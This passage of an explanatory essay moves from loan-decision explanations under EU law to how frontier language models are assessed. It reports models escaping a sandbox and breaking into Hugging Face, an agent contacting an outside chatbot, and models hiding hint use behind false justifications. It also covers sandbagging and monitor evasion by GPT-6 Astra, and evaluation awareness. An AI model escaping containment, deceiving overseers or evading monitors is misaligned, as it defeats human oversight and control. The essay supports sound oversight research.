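| Her income and debt | The record of her application | Output |
| "No other information about you" | The architecture, which has only two inputs | System |
| The requirement for debts above 20,000 euros | The parameters | System |
| The two changes that would have led to approval | Her counterfactuals | Output |
| Review and challenge | Article 22 of the GDPR | Neither |

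A court might accept the notice without its general rule, since the CJEU allows counterfactuals. But the rule makes the notice much more useful. Ana can work out that if she reduced her debt to 22,000 euros, she would need an income of 36,000. She can also see that the lender penalizes large debts heavily and argue that this is unreasonable. A notice that mentioned only income would probably fail, because it would not tell her that the program had also used her debt.

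The rule is also the part the lender is most likely to call a trade secret. It covers only debts above 20,000 euros, but a similar notice for Cal would give the rule for smaller debts, and anyone with both rules would know how the lender decides every application.

Few real models are simple enough for such a notice. If a model had hundreds of inputs, the lender could still find counterfactuals and confirm them by running the model, but it might have only an approximate rule to offer. The CJEU did not say how accurate such a rule must be. A careful lender would at least check that the rule gives the same result as the model for the applicant and for each change the notice suggests.

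### What certification settles for Ana

If the scoring system has passed its conformity assessment, Ana has some reason to think that the provider tested it, documented its design and arranged for people to oversee it. For credit scoring, the provider may carry out this assessment itself. The documentation and records should also make it easier for the lender to explain why it refused her.

A good assessment can reveal problems that no individual notice would. Even a perfect explanation of Ana's case would not show her whether the lender wrongly refuses one group more often than another. An assessor with data on thousands of applicants could find out. This supports Edwards and Veale's view that individual explanations are a weak way to police a system.

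But the assessment does not show that the lender entered Ana's figures correctly, that it used the version of the model the assessor examined, or that her notice is accurate. A notice that states the figures used would be the quickest way to find an error like the clerk's typing mistake in Ben's case.

Certification also does not replace her right to an explanation. The AI Act leaves the GDPR's rights in place, so the lender cannot answer her request by sending a certificate. If she disputes the notice, a court or data protection authority can ask for the model and her records to check whether the system would have approved her if her debt had been 20,000 euros.

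## How are both levels used in assessing frontier language models?

The loan network gives each applicant one score, and that score is what needs explaining. A frontier language model, one of the most capable of its time, may write thousands of words or spend hours running commands on a computer, and its next run on the same request may go differently. Before developers can explain such an output, they have to decide which aspect of it to explain.

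### From one score to a rate

A language model writes one token at a time. The probability of a whole text y, given a request x, is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If each of 500 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the exact text had a probability of about 1 in 10²³. But people want to know why the model refused a request or deleted a file, and hardly ever why it produced that exact wording. It could have refused or deleted the file through many different texts or actions.

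Developers can run the model many times to see how changing the request affects how often it refuses. As with the lender's sampled decisions, this explains the refusal rate but not what happened in a particular run.

Rare behavior is hard to find this way. If a model breaks a security rule in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. If 10,000 independent agents then work on a single problem, the chance that at least one breaks the rule is 63%.

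Researchers can infer little about such conduct from a model's architecture. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model mainly responsible was an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, so nobody could have predicted the break-in from the model's size.

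### What the EU AI Act puts on file

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required their providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists what it must contain, including:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them
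- what the provider designed the model to optimize for
- the training data, computing power and energy consumption

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also describe their evaluations, adversarial testing and fine-tuning. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An assessor can check this from the file, because training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above that threshold.

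But the file contains the number of parameters, not their values. The entry for the loan network would list two inputs, two ReLU units and nine parameters, and a network that rewarded debt could have the same entry. Annex XI also requires "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable", but nobody could describe the relevance of each parameter in a model with billions of them. If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission request access to the model and evaluate it.

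OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both systemic risks under the Act and catastrophic risks under a US law. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight.

Whether a model's architecture lets it reason at length without writing anything down could matter a great deal. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it has to do part of a long calculation in the words it writes. A recurrent design can instead feed internal values back into the network. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, has warned that scaling up such "opaque recurrence" could make it impossible to monitor models through their written reasoning, according to the news site Forkast.

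### Looking inside before release

Developers also have a model's parameters, and they have begun to include evidence from inside the model in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Much of this evidence concerns evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents its situation as a test. A model that behaves well only in tests would pass them all, so developers want to know whether awareness affects the results.

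Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes an experiment on this question. Researchers located internal representations linked to evaluation awareness, inhibited them, and observed the model in honeypots (scenarios that tempt it to misbehave) and in longer audits. A simple way to inhibit a representation is to subtract its direction v, which has length 1, from the model's activations h:

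h′ = h − (h · v)·v

If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), removing the component of h along v leaves (0, 4). With the representations inhibited, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more, but Anthropic did not think the change was large enough to alter its overall assessment and released the model.

The experiment resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that the researchers change an internal value instead of the input. However, directions in a large network overlap, so removing one may disturb others, and this damage may partly explain the extra misbehavior. Researchers can check for this by removing random directions and comparing the results.

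A second case is Claude Mythos Preview, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, reports that an analysis of the model's internals covered transcripts from the main behavioral tests. In about 29% of them, it found signs that the model represented the scenario as a test without writing so. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, says that Anthropic also tracked internal features for deception, reward hacking and distress during training, using software that regularly sampled transcripts.

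Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, although its risk framework had not required this. The internal findings therefore seem to have had more effect on how far Anthropic trusted its tests than on the release.

The third case is Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that it mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did. This has had only modest effects on its behavior so far, but Anthropic called it a trend to watch closely.

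In all three cases, internal evidence helped to interpret behavioral tests, but it does not appear to have stopped a release in any of them. A model's own words have sometimes had a clearer effect. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic said it would not report full results from scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Because the model had often written that it was in a test, Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real situations.

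Other uses of internal evidence are more routine. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried attribution graphs and other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behavior. OpenAI uses internal evidence while its models are working. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the first layer of its internal monitoring consists of activation probes. A typical probe is a small classifier that computes

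score = w · h + b

from the activations h, using weights w and a bias b learned from labeled examples. A high score flags the activity. The later layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response.

A probe uses white-box access but works at the output level, because it flags one piece of behavior. By itself, a high score for "deception" explains little, since it does not show what the deception was about or what caused it.

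### Does written reasoning reveal what drove an answer?

Most frontier models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer. This text looks like a ready-made output-level explanation. It is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another was that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. The researchers first checked that the models were using the hints, then counted how often the chain of thought mentioned them.

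| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the hint, all types | 25% | 39% |
| Mentioned the hint, unauthorized-access type | 41% | 19% |

The unfaithful chains of thought were substantially longer on average, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Faithfulness also tended to be lower on harder questions.

The researchers then trained a version of Claude on difficult math and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning and so report its reasoning more accurately. Faithfulness at first rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to its starting level. But it leveled off at 28% and 20%, even with much more training.

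In a final experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this over 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer. A loan officer who read only such a justification would be worse off than one with no explanation, because the justification would give her a reason to trust the error.

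Chains of thought may still be useful for monitoring despite these results. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to carry out a long plan without written steps. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. A reply to the study's announcement on an online forum, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, makes the same point and warns against treating the paper as strong evidence against monitoring.

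More recent results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests undetected and could sometimes get past monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

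These tests were mostly adversarial. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. Forkast reports that monitors given only a model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. So it may have become easier to monitor Astra's actions but harder to find its reasons for them.

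However, the good results are hard to interpret. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, the news site Transformer reports. Transformer adds that the true rate of awareness may be higher because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. The 41.1% figure cannot be compared directly with the 29% for Mythos Preview, which came from internal signs on different tests.

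### Where explanations could enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with an overall claim, such as "it is safe to let employees use this model", and breaks that claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The developer usually writes it, and a reviewer looks for gaps.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

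In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the protections that such an argument would have to cover. According to 日本時事新聞, a model moves through three stages, and a safety review examines both the model and its safeguards before each move. The table adds places where explanations could support the argument.

| Stage | Main protections | Possible system-level evidence | Possible output-level evidence |
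|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the architecture requires long reasoning to be written down | Probe scores and records of what an agent did |
| Use by employees | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Whether inhibiting evaluation awareness changes behavior | Reasons for misbehavior in replayed coding sessions |
| Public release | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Whether the same internal mechanisms operate in tests and real use | Explanations of incidents that monitors flagged |

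For the research stage, OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on protections that work regardless of the model's goals. For example, showing that a sandbox has no route to the internet requires evidence about the network cables and software, not the model's reasoning.

In September, an agent in training exploited a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. The incident is good evidence that the monitors notice escapes, but poor evidence that staff stop them in time. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

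OpenAI combines several layers of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent or limit the harm. If four layers each missed 10% of dangerous acts and their failures were independent, 1 in 10,000 dangerous acts would get past all four. But two monitors that read the same chain of thought are not independent, since both may fail when the model leaves something out of it. Developers making a safety case therefore have to argue that the layers fail for different reasons. Internal evidence could help because a probe can respond to something the model never writes.

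### How much weight can interpretability carry?

The case for relying on interpretability has become stronger as models have become better at recognizing tests. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem, because the model may recognize them too. By inhibiting evaluation awareness, developers can at least estimate how much it affects the results. Internal methods might also reveal a dangerous mechanism before anything triggers it, such as the one in Hilton's example of a model that changes its behavior in 2032. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that Astra's results underscore the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

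Interpretability cannot yet support a claim that a frontier model has no dangerous mechanism, because researchers have fully decomposed only far smaller models. A search for features linked to deception can find some of them, but nobody knows what share it misses. Developers also usually choose and label features by observing when they are active, so the internal evidence depends on behavioral evidence.

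Behavioral tests measure the conduct that people care about, and they work even if nobody understands the model. They still seem to decide most questions. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, not because of anything found inside the models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing.

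*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's tests without being better aligned than Sol. It questions a honeypot test in which OpenAI put a second "flag", a string that counts as proof of success, in the software surrounding a set of hard hacking problems. OpenAI partly accepts the general point, since it added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

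For now, internal evidence is probably most useful for checking whether a behavioral result means what it appears to mean. A low rate of misbehavior is more convincing if it stays low when researchers inhibit evaluation awareness. Outsiders can rarely run this check because it requires access to the model's parameters. OpenAI has begun to address this with a pilot program, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which four outside organizations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.
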